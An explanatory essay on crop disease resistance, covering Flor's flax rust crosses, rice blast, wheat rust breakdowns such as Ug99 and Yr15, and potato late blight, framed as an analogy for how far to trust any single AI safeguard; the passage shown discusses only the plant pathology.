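# Crop resistance breakdown and monoculture epidemics, and what they imply for relying on one AI safeguard

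## How crops resist disease and why one gene is easily defeated

Plant disease resistance is a plant's inherited ability to stop or limit infection by a pathogen (a fungus, bacterium, virus or other organism that causes disease). The study of its genetics dates to 1905, when Biffen showed that resistance to yellow rust in wheat follows the ratios Mendel had found in peas, as Pati, Sandhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants*. Resistance is cheap for farmers because the protection comes with the seed, and breeders have often relied on one strong gene planted over very large areas. In many of those cases the pathogen changed and the gene stopped working, sometimes within a few years. AI developers face a comparable decision about how far to trust any single safeguard (a measure meant to stop a system from causing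 or assisting harm, such as refusal training, an output filter or monitoring). Whether the crop record is relevant to that decision depends on why the crop defences failed.

### Resistance genes, effectors and races

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. A resistance gene, or R gene, is a plant gene whose product detects a particular pathogen molecule and triggers the plant's defences. Most of these molecules are effectors, which a pathogen puts into or onto a plant to help infect it.

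A pathogen gene for an effector that some R gene detects is called an avirulence gene, because a strain carrying it cannot infect plants with the matching R gene. That strain is avirulent on those plants, while a strain that can infect them is virulent. Virulence in this sense is either present or absent, and always relative to a given R gene. Aggressiveness is a separate property that describes how much disease a strain causes on a plant it can infect.

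Pathologists test strains on varieties with different R genes and group those that overcome the same set of genes into a race. Strains of the same race may be only distantly related. A clone, by contrast, is a single lineage that spreads by asexual reproduction, so its members are near-copies of one ancestor.

Plants can also resist disease without relying on the detection of one molecule. Partial resistance (also called quantitative resistance) slows disease without stopping it, and usually comes from many genes with small effects, such as those that contribute to chemical or physical barriers or produce enzymes that attack the fungus. McDonald and Linde (2002), in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*, note that it rarely protects a plant completely but tends to work against every strain and does not usually collapse all at once. Resistance of any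 kind is called durable only after it has stayed effective through long and widespread use in places where the disease is present, so nobody can certify it in advance.

### Flor's flax rust crosses

Harold Flor, a plant pathologist with the US Department of Agriculture in Fargo, North Dakota, worked out how R genes and avirulence genes correspond by studying flax and the fungus that causes flax rust. The fungus completes its sexual cycle on flax and needs no second host plant, which made controlled crosses between rust strains practical. Flor first described the relationship in a 1942 paper.

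One of his crosses paired rust race 22 with race 24. He let the hybrids fertilise themselves and tested the resulting second generation on a range of flax varieties. Miah (1967), in *Genetics of Host-Parasite Relationships Between Sunflowers and Sunflower Rust*, a doctoral thesis that also re-examines Flor's work, gives the counts for 133 second-generation cultures from the figures that Flor published in 1946. Five of the varieties show the pattern:

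| Flax variety | Avirulent cultures | Virulent cultures | Ratio Flor fitted | Rust genes implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa 770B | 101 | 32 | 3:1 | one |
| Bombay | 105 | 28 | 3:1 | one |
| Bolley Golden | 127 | 6 | 15:1 | two |
| Italia Roma | 124 | 9 | 15:1 | two |
| Morye | 130 | 3 | 63:1 | three |

The ratios depend on how many working copies of a gene each offspring inherits. Flax rust has two copies of each gene at the stage that infects flax. If a strain with two working copies of an avirulence gene is crossed with a strain that has none, the hybrid has one working copy, which is enough for the plant to detect the rust. When the hybrid fertilises itself, each offspring has a one-half chance of getting a non-working copy from each side, so a quarter of the offspring have no working copy and escape detection. Of the 133 offspring, about 33 should therefore escape detection, and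 Flor found 32 that did on Ottawa 770B.

Suppose a variety has two R genes, each detecting a different effector. Either gene can stop the infection, so a rust culture infects the plant only if it lacks working copies of both avirulence genes. The chance of that is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16 (about 8 of 133 cultures). With three R genes, it is 1 in 64, or about 2 cultures.

Crosses between flax plants, the rust's host, produced the same sort of ratio. Flor crossed the varieties Kenya and Ottawa 770B and exposed 64 second-generation plants to rust race 68. Of these, 48 resisted it and 16 did not, which is exactly the 3:1 ratio expected if a single dominant R gene controls resistance.

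The number of rust genes involved matched the number of R genes in the flax, which by then was more surprising than finding that a single gene mattered in either organism. On a flax variety with one R gene against the avirulent parent race, the rust progeny fell into the ratios expected for one gene, and on varieties with two, three or four R genes they fell into the ratios expected for two, three or four. If infection depended on the general vigour of the fungus, these numbers would have no reason to match. They match if each R gene is paired with a specific gene in the fungus, which biologists call the gene-for-gene relationship. A pair stops the disease only when the plant has the R gene and the pathogen has the corresponding avirulence gene.

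The data are messier than the table suggests. On three other varieties, Miah found 110 avirulent cultures and 23 virulent ones, which is too few virulent cultures to fit a 3:1 ratio well. On two more, both parent races were virulent but 17 of the 133 offspring were not, which a single pair of genes cannot explain. Miah also noticed that Flor had counted moderately virulent cultures as avirulent on Italia Roma and Morye but as virulent on another variety, and that the neat ratios for Italia Roma and Morye depended on that choice. After later crosses, researchers attributed several such oddities to extra rust genes that inhibit the avirulence gene. Other crops have exceptions too. *Association mapping with a diverse population of Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici* mentions several R genes against wheat stripe rust for which avirulence turned out to be recessive, the reverse of what Flor usually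 found.

Molecular biologists have since isolated the genes themselves, so these complaints are less serious than they would be if the ratios were the only evidence. According to *The genome sequence and effector complement of the flax rust pathogen*, the flax R genes encode receptors inside the plant cell, and the rust avirulence genes encode secreted proteins that activate those receptors. Researchers have also found the gene-for-gene relationship in most plants and the pathogens adapted to them.

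### From detection to cell death

In outline, a spore lands on a leaf and germinates, and the fungus grows into the leaf. Plant cells have a first layer of detectors for molecules that many microbes share, but the fungus secretes effectors that suppress the defences these detectors switch on. If the plant lacks the right R gene, the leaf becomes diseased.

In a plant with the right R gene, a receptor detects one of the effectors, either by binding to it or by responding to what it does to the plant's own proteins. The activated receptors then assemble into a complex that sets off calcium signals within the cell (Chai, 2023), leading to an immune response and often to the death of the infected cell. Rusts and mildews feed on living tissue, so a ring of dead cells around the entry point leaves them with nothing to grow on, and the plant loses only a small spot of leaf.

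This kind of resistance depends on the plant detecting one molecule made by the pathogen, the effector. The pathogen can change or lose this molecule in several ways. A point mutation (a change to one letter of the DNA) can alter the effector's shape so that the receptor no longer responds. A transposon, a piece of DNA that moves about the genome, can land in the effector gene and break it. A deletion can remove the gene completely, and silencing can switch it off while leaving its sequence intact. In each case the receptor still works but no longer has a molecule it can detect.

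A pathogen can escape detection much more easily than a plant can regain the ability to detect it. Almost any damage to the avirulence gene lets the pathogen escape, but to detect the new strain, the plant needs a receptor that fits some other effector, which is a much more specific change.

Effectors are useful to the pathogen, which might hold it back from discarding them. Avirulence genes evolved because they promote infection, as The Sainsbury Laboratory's *50 Years of Plant Immunity Breakthroughs* points out, so a strain that discards one may infect less well. The reduction varies between effectors, and for some it seems too small to matter.

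### Rice blast

Rice blast shows how readily this happens in the field. The fungus *Pyricularia oryzae* (*Magnaporthe oryzae* in many papers) causes the disease. Baudin's *Pyricularia oryzae* (2024) cites an estimate that it destroys 5% of the world's rice production each year. Geneticists have identified dozens of R genes against the fungus, but resistant varieties often lose some or all of their resistance within three to five years, according to *The Geographic Distribution and Natural Variation of the Rice Blast Fungus*.

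Valent (2025), in *Dynamic Gene-for-Gene Interactions Undermine Durable Resistance*, traces this speed to the high mutation rates of the fungus's avirulence genes. Flor had already seen that an R gene should last longer where the matching avirulence gene seldom mutates. Blast is close to the worst case. The fungus is haploid, so it has to lose only one copy of an avirulence gene to escape the matching R gene. Its most changeable avirulence genes are prone to deletion, and they also turn up at new places on the chromosomes. Valent takes this to mean that the fungus loses such genes when farmers plant the matching R gene and can regain them later. *Multiple Translocation of the AVR-Pita Effector Gene among Chromosomes* likewise reports that fungal populations often recover lost avirulence genes, which suggests that the effectors are useful to the fungus.

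*Loss and Natural Variations of Blast Fungal Avirulence Genes* reports several of these routes in 383 blast samples from 13 prefectures in China's Sichuan Basin. The researchers looked for eight avirulence genes. Three were missing from the samples of at least seven prefectures, and others carried inserted DNA. The researchers then tested samples on rice lines that each had one known R gene. Samples without the avirulence gene *AVR-Pia* infected rice with the matching R gene *Pia*, and samples with altered versions of two other avirulence genes infected the rice lines that should have detected them.

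The fungus also differs from place to place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Function and evolution of Magnaporthe oryzae avirulence gene AvrPib*, tested 60 samples from each of five Chinese populations against the R gene *Pib*. Virulent samples were uncommon in the far north-east and much more common in the south, which they attribute to selection by the rice itself. *Avirulence genes of Magnaporthe oryzae are a pathogen defense arsenal* compares two earlier surveys, one that found the gene *AVR-Pita* in about 64% of its samples and one that found it in none. The matching R gene would give useful protection against the first population and none against the second.

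### How many mutants, and how fast they spread

McDonald and Linde use an illustrative rate of one spore in 100,000 carrying a new mutation that disables a given avirulence gene. At that rate, a million spores would include 10 mutants on average, and a hundred million would include 1,000. If every spore has the same chance of mutating, independently of the others, the probability that a million spores include no mutant is only about 1 in 22,000, so a large population almost certainly contains one already.

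A small trial can easily miss this. If a breeder's plot receives ten thousand spores, the expected number of mutants is 0.1, and nine times out of ten there will be none. The new variety will then look immune, because no spore on that plot can infect it.

For fungi with two copies of each gene, such as the rusts, the calculation is too pessimistic as it stands, because a strain with two working copies would have to lose both. Two independent losses at this rate would occur together once in ten billion spores. But many strains are already halfway there. Miah lists a series of studies in which most rust races turned out to carry mixed pairs of genes, and in *Association mapping with a diverse population of Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici* most of the stem rust samples that the barley gene *Rpg1* could still stop had only one copy of the version it detects. For those, one mutation is again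 enough. (Combining several R genes in one plant, which breeders call a stack or pyramid, raises the number of losses that the pathogen needs, with arithmetic and difficulties of its own.)

Ten mutants in a million do no visible harm. McDonald and Linde stress that mutation alone would not defeat a resistance gene, and that the damage comes when selection multiplies the mutants. How fast the mutants multiply depends on how much of the crop carries the gene.

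Suppose a fraction *c* of the plants carry the resistance gene. Virulent spores can infect any plant they land on, while avirulent spores can infect only the remaining 1 − *c*. If each successful spore leaves *m* offspring, then in one generation the number of virulent spores grows by a factor of *m* and the number of avirulent spores by a factor of *m*(1 − *c*). The ratio of virulent to avirulent spores therefore multiplies by 1/(1 − *c*) every generation, whatever the value of *m*. That factor measures the selection pressure, which is the reproductive advantage that a defence gives to the variants that survive it.

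Starting from one virulent strain in a million:

| Fraction of crop with the gene (*c*) | Odds multiply each generation by | Generations until half the population is virulent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | about 131 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 |

Starting at a frequency of one in 100,000, the mutation rate above, lowers the figures only to 5 generations for *c* = 0.9 and about 17 for *c* = 0.5. The planted fraction has a much larger effect than the starting frequency. This is one argument for variety mixtures, in which farmers grow varieties with different resistances together in one field, so that no single gene covers most of the crop.

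The model is a crude one. It assumes that the R gene stops avirulent strains completely, that spores land at random across the whole crop, that the population is too large for luck to wipe out the mutants, that no strains arrive from elsewhere, and that virulence has no cost. Random landing is a fair approximation for rusts and powdery mildews, whose spores can travel across a continent, and a poor one for fungi that spread by rain splash. Immigration and sexual recombination can both bring in virulent strains without any new mutation, and so shorten the process. (McDonald and Linde build these differences into a scheme for ranking pathogens by risk.)

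Virulence spreads more slowly if virulent strains reproduce less. If they leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring, the multiplier becomes (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the protected fraction of the crop, and virulence still spreads whenever *s* is smaller than *c*. With half the crop protected, a 10% reduction in offspring lengthens the spread from 20 generations to about 24. With 90% protected, the reduction would have to be at least 90% to keep virulence from spreading.

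### Boom and bust

Farmers plant a resistant variety widely because it works, and then a pathogen that overcomes its resistance spreads through it. Plant pathologists call this pattern boom and bust. According to McDonald and Linde, it is best documented in the rusts and powdery mildews of cereals, where a single R gene with a large effect had usually spread over a large area before the bust.

The cycle is close to unavoidable because a variety that stays free of disease attracts more growers, which raises *c* and therefore the multiplier. In an invented case with five pathogen generations a season, farmers plant the new gene on 10% of the crop in the first year, then 30%, 60% and 80%. Virulent strains start at one in a million. They are still below two in a million after the first season and reach about one in 100,000 after the second. After the third they are roughly one in a thousand,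 which a survey of a few hundred samples would probably miss. After the fourth they are three quarters of the population.

Different adoption figures would make the collapse come earlier or later, so its similarity to the three to five years that rice varieties often last does not test the model. The overall pattern is less sensitive to those figures. For three seasons the farmers in this example have good reason to plant more of the variety, and in the fourth it fails on most of the land at once.

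## Wheat rusts and the repeated loss of single genes

Wheat has three rust diseases, each caused by a different fungus: stem rust, leaf rust (brown rust in Britain) and yellow rust (stripe rust in North America). Breeders name resistance genes after the disease, so *Sr31* acts against stem rust and *Yr15* against yellow rust.

Biffen's finding that yellow rust resistance follows Mendel's ratios meant that breeders could move that resistance between varieties by crossing. But in the 1910s Elvin Stakman, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, found that the stem rust fungus consists of many races, so a variety could resist rust for years and then succumb when another race became common. *The past, present and future of breeding rust resistant wheat* (Ellis, Lagudah and colleagues, 2014) describes how new strains overcame single resistance (R) genes, often within a few years of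 a variety's release.

### Stem rust in North America

Severe stem rust epidemics struck the United States in 1919, 1920, 1923, 1927, 1935, 1953 and 1954. *Emergence and Spread of New Races of Wheat Stem Rust Fungus* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues, 2015) reports that Minnesota and North Dakota lost more than a quarter of their wheat crop on average in these epidemics. Race 15B of the fungus caused the epidemics of the early 1950s. It could infect many of the varieties farmers had planted as resistant, including wheats whose resistance came from a variety called Hope.

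Since 1954 North America has had only local outbreaks. Singh and colleagues attribute this to breeders starting to release varieties with several R genes each, and to governments removing barberry, the shrub on which the stem rust fungus reproduces sexually, from around the wheat regions. Without barberry the fungus cannot easily combine virulences from different parents, so a lineage facing several R genes has to collect the mutations one after another. Ellis and colleagues add that planting only resistant varieties keeps the rust population small, so there are fewer spores in which a mutation can occur. These changes overlapped, so the history alone does not show how much each contributed.

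### The rye segment

In the first half of the twentieth century, breeders crossed wheat with rye, producing wheats in which one arm of a rye chromosome had replaced the corresponding wheat arm. The rye arm carries the stem rust resistance gene *Sr31*, along with genes against leaf rust, yellow rust (*Yr9*) and powdery mildew, and it can also raise yield. Breeders worldwide got the rye arm largely through two Soviet varieties, Kavkaz and Aurora, and *Challenges and prospects for developing genetic resistance in common wheat* notes that they used it especially to improve yield. *Sr31* therefore spread even where nobody was selecting for it.

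More than 300 wheat varieties carried the segment by the end of the century, according to *A novel resource for genomics of Triticeae*, and one database now lists 1,119 varieties and breeding lines with it. *Identification of wheat stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars* reports *Sr31* in 37 of 65 varieties examined from the Chinese province of Hebei.

The gene worked against every known race of stem rust worldwide for about 30 years, but the mutation arithmetic for a typical R gene implies that one planted this widely would fail in a few seasons. Virulent mutants may have been far rarer than one spore in 100,000, or they may have reproduced poorly. Ellis and colleagues call the gene's durability an intriguing question and leave it open.

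Breeders often describe a resistance gene that stops every tested strain as "broad spectrum", as if it were a different kind of gene. Ellis and colleagues object that the label means only that all the strains tested so far still have the matching avirulence gene. The resistance gene's receptor works like any other, and there is no reason to expect it to last longer.

### Ug99 and the genes that came next

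Stem rust appeared in a nursery in Uganda on wheat lines known to carry *Sr31*. Singh and colleagues date the detection to 1998. Jin's *Emerging virulent stem rust race (Ug99)* dates it to 1999, the year in the race's name. Pathologists found the race in Kenya in 2001, Ethiopia in 2003, Sudan and Yemen in 2006, Iran in 2007 and Egypt in 2014.

The obvious response was to rely on genes that still stopped Ug99, and *Sr24* and *Sr36* were two of them. Close relatives of Ug99 soon overcame both. Singh and colleagues list eight races in the lineage, of which six show the sequence:

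| Race | First found | *Sr31* | *Sr24* | *Sr36* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTKSK (Ug99) | Uganda, 1998 | defeated | effective | effective |
| TTKSF | South Africa, 2000 | effective | effective | effective |
| TTKST | Kenya, 2006 | defeated | defeated | effective |
| TTTSK | Kenya, 2007 | defeated | effective | defeated |
| PTKST | Ethiopia, 2007 | defeated | defeated | effective |
| TTKSP | South Africa, 2007 | effective | defeated | effective |

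TTKSF cannot infect wheat that carries *Sr31*. Singh and colleagues think it or a close ancestor most likely founded the lineage, if the lineage arose by mutation alone, but they do not rule out sexual reproduction on an African barberry. Races both with and without virulence to *Sr31* have overcome *Sr24*, which suggests that the fungus did so more than once. But *Sr24* has remained effective in Australia, according to Ellis and colleagues.

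By 2015 the Ug99 lineage had overcome 34 stem rust resistance genes, and at least 39 still worked against it. Singh and colleagues attach warnings to all but six of the 39, noting that other races already overcome the gene, that it is too weak under heavy disease, that it comes with undesirable traits, or that nobody has tested it against Ug99 in the field.

The Ethiopian variety Digalu shows why the first of those warnings matters. It carried *SrTmp*, which stopped the Ug99 races known at the time, and it became the country's most widely grown wheat variety. But it was susceptible to another race, TKTTF, which probably came from the Middle East. Surveyors first found TKTTF in Ethiopia in August 2012 and did not find it again until October 2013. By mid-November, a severe epidemic had begun on Digalu that affected more than 10,000 hectares and caused losses of up to 100%. An early warning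 and heavy fungicide use did not protect the next season's crop, because there was no seed of varieties that resisted TKTTF. Variants of Ug99 have since overcome *SrTmp* as well, according to *Ug99 (Race TTKSK)*, a page by CIMMYT, the international wheat and maize breeding centre in Mexico.

CIMMYT estimates that 80–90% of the world's wheat varieties are susceptible to Ug99 or its variants, which is a measure of exposure rather than damage. *Sr31* still protects wheat in Russia, and the Hebei varieties that carry it resisted every race in two years of field tests.

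### Yellow rust from abroad

Until 2010, the yellow rust fungus in north-west Europe reproduced only asexually. Brown (2021) explains in *Achievements in breeding cereals with durable disease resistance in Northwest Europe* that the fungus gained virulences step by step, and breeders could use surveys of the existing races to identify which varieties were at risk. Britain had run such a survey since 1967, after yellow rust overcame the variety Rothwell Perdix.

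In 2011 a far more diverse rust population appeared across western Europe. Researchers later traced its origin to eastern Asia, where the fungus reproduces sexually on barberry and related shrubs. It quickly overcame the major resistance genes in the wheat varieties Warrior and Torch, and the population shifted again in 2014 and 2016. A survey of European rust before 2011 could not have predicted this, because the virulent strains had evolved elsewhere. Something similar happened in Australia in 2002, when an incoming strain overcame many of the genes that breeders had used successfully against a population that arrived in 1979.

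These arrivals are only partly explained by an influential idea from Thorvaldur Johnson, a Canadian plant pathologist. He argued in 1961 that people guide the evolution of rusts through the varieties they plant, so breeders largely determine which races become common. This fits the boom-and-bust cases well, and it also fits cases where a strain declines because farmers stop growing the wheats it infects. But European breeders' choice of varieties did not produce the strains of 2011 and affected only how they fared after they arrived.

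### The claim that the cycle has ended

Brown, of the John Innes Centre in Norwich, argues that boom and bust is "for the most part long gone" from cereals in north-west Europe. The best evidence comes from powdery mildew. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s, breeders introduced a new mildew gene into spring barley about once every three years, and the fungus overcame all of them, sometimes within two years. Combinations of the genes did no better. Breeders then turned to *mlo*, an unusual single gene that has lasted, and to partial resistance. Mildew on spring barley is now a much smaller problem. In wheat, where *mlo* played no part, selection for partial resistance has made mildew hard to find in the drier parts of Britain.

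Brown also uses the UK's Recommended List, which rates varieties from 1 (very susceptible) to 9 (nearly immune). On the 2021/22 list, more than 70% of winter wheat and winter barley varieties scored at least 5 for every main fungal leaf disease.

These ratings are not enough evidence on their own because, as Brown points out, a strong R gene gives a variety a high score and hides how much partial resistance lies behind it. A better test is whether varieties stay resistant when the rust population changes, and the evidence for that is good. The partial resistance of many wheats continued to work after 2011, and the varieties Crusoe and Revelation kept very strong yellow rust resistance through the shifts of 2014 and 2016. Breeders still use single genes and expect rust to overcome them, but partial resistance limits the damage when it does. One weakness of this approach, Brown notes, is that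 most of the R genes in new varieties are unidentified, so it is hard to know how many varieties share one.

### The loss of *Yr15*

Many of them shared *Yr15*, a gene that breeders had moved into bread wheat from wild emmer in the late 1980s and used widely from the late 1990s. It gave nearly complete protection against yellow rust for over three decades. AHDB, the British levy board that publishes the Recommended List, reported in *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025) that the gene had stopped strains from a worldwide collection of more than 3,000. The Global Rust Reference Center's *Yr15-virulence in Yellow Rust Confirmed in Continental Europe* (2025) mentions one virulent sample, from 2002, among thousands from more than 50 countries.

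In late March 2025, yellow rust appeared on supposedly resistant varieties in a trial near Sunderland, and similar reports soon followed from southern Scotland to East Anglia. Genetic analysis in *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* placed the new strain within Warrior(-), a lineage already established in Europe, so the virulence had probably arisen locally this time. AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* (2025) says the mutation probably occurred in late 2024.

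If that date is right, the strain spread faster than the simple model of random landing allows. The 20 or so generations that it gives for a half-protected crop are more than yellow rust is likely to complete in one winter and spring. Part of the explanation may be that spores do not land at random. Most fall near their source, and inside a field of a single *Yr15* variety the protected fraction is close to 100%. (About three quarters of the 24 British samples tested in detail were virulent, but people tend to send in rust from varieties that should be clean, so the share in the whole population was probably lower.)

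Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust risk narrows winter wheat choice for 2025-26* (2025) reported that affected varieties covered almost 60% of the UK wheat area, though later estimates are a little over half. Only about a third of the varieties on the Recommended List seem to carry the gene, so widely grown varieties were more likely to carry it than the others. Ten varieties account for 75% of the national wheat area.

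The results are mixed for Brown's claim, which holds up better for mildew than for yellow rust. A dozen varieties lost between two and five rating points. About half of the list lost no more than one point, including some wheats that had other effective genes besides *Yr15*. Fungicides still controlled the new strain, and a dry spring helped farmers spray on time. This was a much milder bust than Digalu's, but it was still a bust, and it happened because one gene had come to protect half the crop in the region where the cycle was supposed to be mostly over.

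### Rust resistance in 2026

The new strain survived the winter. Niab's *Wheat Rusts* (2026), a summary from the institute that runs the British survey, reports that 34 of the season's first 56 samples came from *Yr15* varieties. On the continent, laboratory tests have confirmed virulence to *Yr15* in countries from France to Sweden. The Global Rust Reference Center's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026* (2026) describes tests on more than 120 varieties from seven countries, which differed greatly in how far they depended on the gene.

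Seedlings have lost the most protection. Before the breakdown, 13 of the 38 winter wheats on the UK list resisted yellow rust as seedlings, but by spring 2026 only one did, according to FarmingUK's *Yellow rust reports rise in winter wheat varieties across the UK* (2026).

Breeders have replacement genes. *Yr5* was among those that stopped all the British strains Niab tested, although *Evaluation of the Potential Risk Posed by Emerging Yr5-Virulent and Predominant Races* describes strains in Türkiye that overcome it. The John Innes Centre is searching a collection of traditional wheats from the 1920s and 1930s. Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026) reports that 32 of 33 lines that resist the Warrior strains also resist the new one. Researchers have engineered stacks of several genes against stem rust, but Kwiatek, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026)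 note in *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)* that there is already a strain virulent to several genes in one such stack.

The UK list for 2027/28 includes a new wheat, KWS Checkmate, with a yellow rust rating of 9. Mayflower also had a 9 before its resistance failed in 2025. The ratings are based on disease observed in the field, and breeders do not always disclose which genes a variety carries, so a farmer cannot tell from the score whether the resistance depends on one gene or many.

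## Potato late blight from the Irish famine to the defeat of wild-species genes

Late blight is the most damaging disease of potatoes. Its cause, *Phytophthora infestans*, is an oomycete, an organism that grows in threads and spreads by spores like a fungus but belongs to a different branch of life. *Late blight resistance genes in potato breeding* (Paluchowska, Śliwka and Yin, 2022) cites an estimate that lost crops and chemical control together cost more than €9 billion a year. Resistance (R) genes in potatoes have mostly failed sooner than the wheat gene *Sr31*, which protected against every known race of stem rust for about 30 years. An early potato variety that combined three R genes also lost its resistance.

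### How blight spreads

Infection begins when a sporangium, a small case of spores, lands on a wet leaf and releases spores that germinate and grow into the tissue. At first the pathogen feeds on living cells and the leaf looks healthy. Dark, water-soaked patches appear only later, when the pathogen kills the cells, as Berindean, Taoutaou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modern Breeding Strategies and Tools for Durable Late Blight Resistance in Potato*. New sporangia form in a white down on the underside of the leaf. In warm, humid weather the disease can rapidly destroy the foliage of a whole crop, and rain washes spores into the soil, where they infect the tubers. Infected tubers that survive the winter can start the next year's epidemic.

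Cooke, Kessel and colleagues estimate in *Update on the population of Phytophthora infestans across Europe via EuroBlight monitoring* that a hectare of potatoes produces about 1.5 billion spores when only 1% of the crop is diseased. At the illustrative rate of one in 100,000, 15,000 of those spores would carry a new mutation that disables a given avirulence gene. Most strains have two copies of each gene, as rusts do, but one spore in ten billion would still have new mutations disabling both, which is about one spore for every seven hectares.

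*P. infestans* has two mating types, A1 and A2, and needs both to reproduce sexually. Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes and produces thick-walled oospores, which can survive in the soil. Where only one mating type is present, the pathogen spreads as clones, as it did almost everywhere outside Mexico until the late 1970s.

### The Irish famine

Europeans grew potatoes for three centuries without blight. The disease broke out in the United States in 1843 (Saville, Martin and Ristaino, 2016, *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*). It reached Europe in 1845 and spread from Belgium across the mainland, then to Britain and Ireland. Many of Ireland's poor lived largely on potatoes, especially one variety, the Lumper. Farmers grow potatoes from tubers rather than from true seed, so all Lumper plants were genetic copies of one another. In the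 Great Famine, usually dated from 1845 to 1852, about a million people died and another million had to leave the island (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, 2013, *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*).

The evidence only partly supports the common use of the famine as the classic example of genetic uniformity leading to disaster. Yoshida and colleagues sequenced pathogen DNA from 11 dried potato and tomato leaves collected between 1845 and 1896 in Ireland, Britain, continental Europe and North America. All carried the same lineage, which the researchers named HERB-1, so an unusually destructive Irish strain cannot explain why Ireland suffered most. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* argues that HERB-1 was not extraordinarily virulent anywhere, and that the epidemic was so severe because nineteenth-century potatoes, including the Lumper, were extremely susceptible.

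Blight also destroyed crops in countries that did not rely on the Lumper. A mixture of the varieties then available would probably have done Irish farmers little good, because a mixture helps only if some of the plants resist the disease, and the other varieties were susceptible too. Europe's potatoes had never been exposed to this pathogen, and breeders did not start bringing in resistance genes from wild potatoes until the early twentieth century. Still, the Lumper may have fared worse than some other varieties, and planting fields of identical plants certainly did nothing to slow the epidemic.

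Ireland differed more clearly in how much its people depended on potatoes for food, which is how Yoshida and colleagues explain the catastrophe there. After the harvest failed, the death toll depended on whether poor families could buy other food and on what relief the British government provided. Greater genetic diversity in the potato crop would not have resolved these problems of poverty and policy.

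The famine also differed from the wheat failures because no resistance gene had protected the Lumper, so there was no period of successful resistance for the pathogen to end. The famine is good evidence of the danger of relying on one crop with no substitute, but we can learn very little from it about how quickly a pathogen defeats a resistance gene.

### Eleven genes from a Mexican potato

The first breeding efforts after the famine produced potatoes with partial resistance. In the early twentieth century, breeders began crossing potatoes with *Solanum demissum*, a wild species from Mexico, and eventually identified 11 R genes in it, numbered *R1* to *R11*. *Breeding for host resistance* (White and Shaw, 2010) describes how many breeders expected these genes to cure blight. A plant with one of the genes could be completely immune to the strains around it.

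Pathologists classified strains by testing them on 11 potatoes, each meant to carry one of the genes. They named each race after the genes it could overcome, so race 1,2,3,4 infects plants with any of the first four. *New R genes in Solanum demissum lindl. And their complementary races* (Malcolmson and Black, 1966) described more R genes from *S. demissum* and the races that overcame them. By 1969 pathologists had recorded 70 races in Britain, according to a catalogue entry for *Races of Phytophthora infestans occurring in Great Britain* (Malcolmson, 1969).

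Pentland Dell, a British variety with *R1*, *R2* and *R3*, was an early test of whether resistance from several genes combined would last. It was immune to the British pathogen population when farmers first grew it. White and Shaw report that control failed four years after commercial growing began, as the planted area increased and strains that could overcome all three genes became common. Stewart, Bradshaw and Mackay, in *Assessing potato germplasm for resistance to late blight*, date the release to 1961 and the collapse to six years later, while *Utilizing “Omic” Technologies to Identify and Prioritize Novel Sources of Resistance* gives 1963 and four years. Both put the failure at around 1967.

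Some strains had probably adapted to part of Pentland Dell's gene combination before the variety existed. The review by Paluchowska and colleagues lists *R1* in Craigs Snow White, a variety of 1941, and *R3* in Pentland Ace, a variety of 1952. The pathogen could therefore make the three changes it needed at different times, even though it could not yet combine them through sex in Britain. This makes Pentland Dell's failure weak evidence against combining genes that the pathogen has never met. (Later sequencing suggests that Pentland Dell had four genes, not three, because *R3* turned out to be two neighbouring genes, *R3a* and *R3b*.)

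Most of the other *S. demissum* genes have fared no better. *Population Structure of Phytophthora infestans from a Single Location in Poland* reports on 226 isolates, which are strains grown in the laboratory, each from one infected sample. Of these, 99% could infect plants with *R1*, *R3*, *R4* or *R7*, 81% could infect plants with *R10*, and 92% could infect plants with *R11*.

*R8* and *R9* looked better. *Genome Analyses of an Aggressive and Invasive Lineage* reports that EU13, a clone that spread widely in Europe in the 2000s, infected every plant in the test set except the ones for these two genes. However, the plant labelled *R8* carries four R genes and the one labelled *R9* carries seven, so a combination of genes may have stopped a strain that fails to infect them.

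### New genes and a more varied pathogen

In the 1980s new strains of both mating types reached Europe and replaced the old clone. Li, van der Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Population Dynamics of Phytophthora infestans in the Netherlands*, studied 652 isolates collected from Dutch potato fields between 2000 and 2009. They found 322 genotypes, most of which appeared only once, while three clones made up 31% of the isolates. Sexual reproduction was producing new genotypes, a few of which then multiplied asexually.

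Breeders meanwhile looked for genes in other wild potatoes. Most of these genes' names combine the prefix *Rpi*, for resistance to *P. infestans*, with an abbreviation of the species. *Rpi-blb1* and *Rpi-blb2* come from *Solanum bulbocastanum* in Mexico, *Rpi-vnt1* from *S. venturii* in Argentina and *Rpi-chc1* from *S. chacoense* in South America. *R8* belongs to the older *S. demissum* series, but breeders have taken new interest in it because it kept working after most of the others had failed.

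Breeders took more than 45 years to move a single R gene, *Rpi-blb2*, from the wild potato *S. bulbocastanum* into registered varieties. The species does not cross readily with the cultivated potato, so in 1959 they started by crossing it with a second wild species. They doubled the chromosomes of the offspring, crossed those with a third species, and then crossed the result with cultivated potatoes. After several more rounds, they registered the varieties Toluca in 2006 and Bionica in 2008, both with the gene.

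Several of the new genes stopped a wide range of strains, so breeders hoped they would last longer. The best argument for this hope is that the pathogen cannot infect plants well without some effectors, so an R gene that detects one of them should be hard to escape.

This argument has limits, because an effector can be indispensable and still change enough to escape detection. Paluchowska and colleagues suggest that the effector *R3a* detects may be essential, since strains everywhere have kept it and make a lot of it early in infection. But the pathogen also has a version that differs by only two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and plants with *R3a* do not detect that version.

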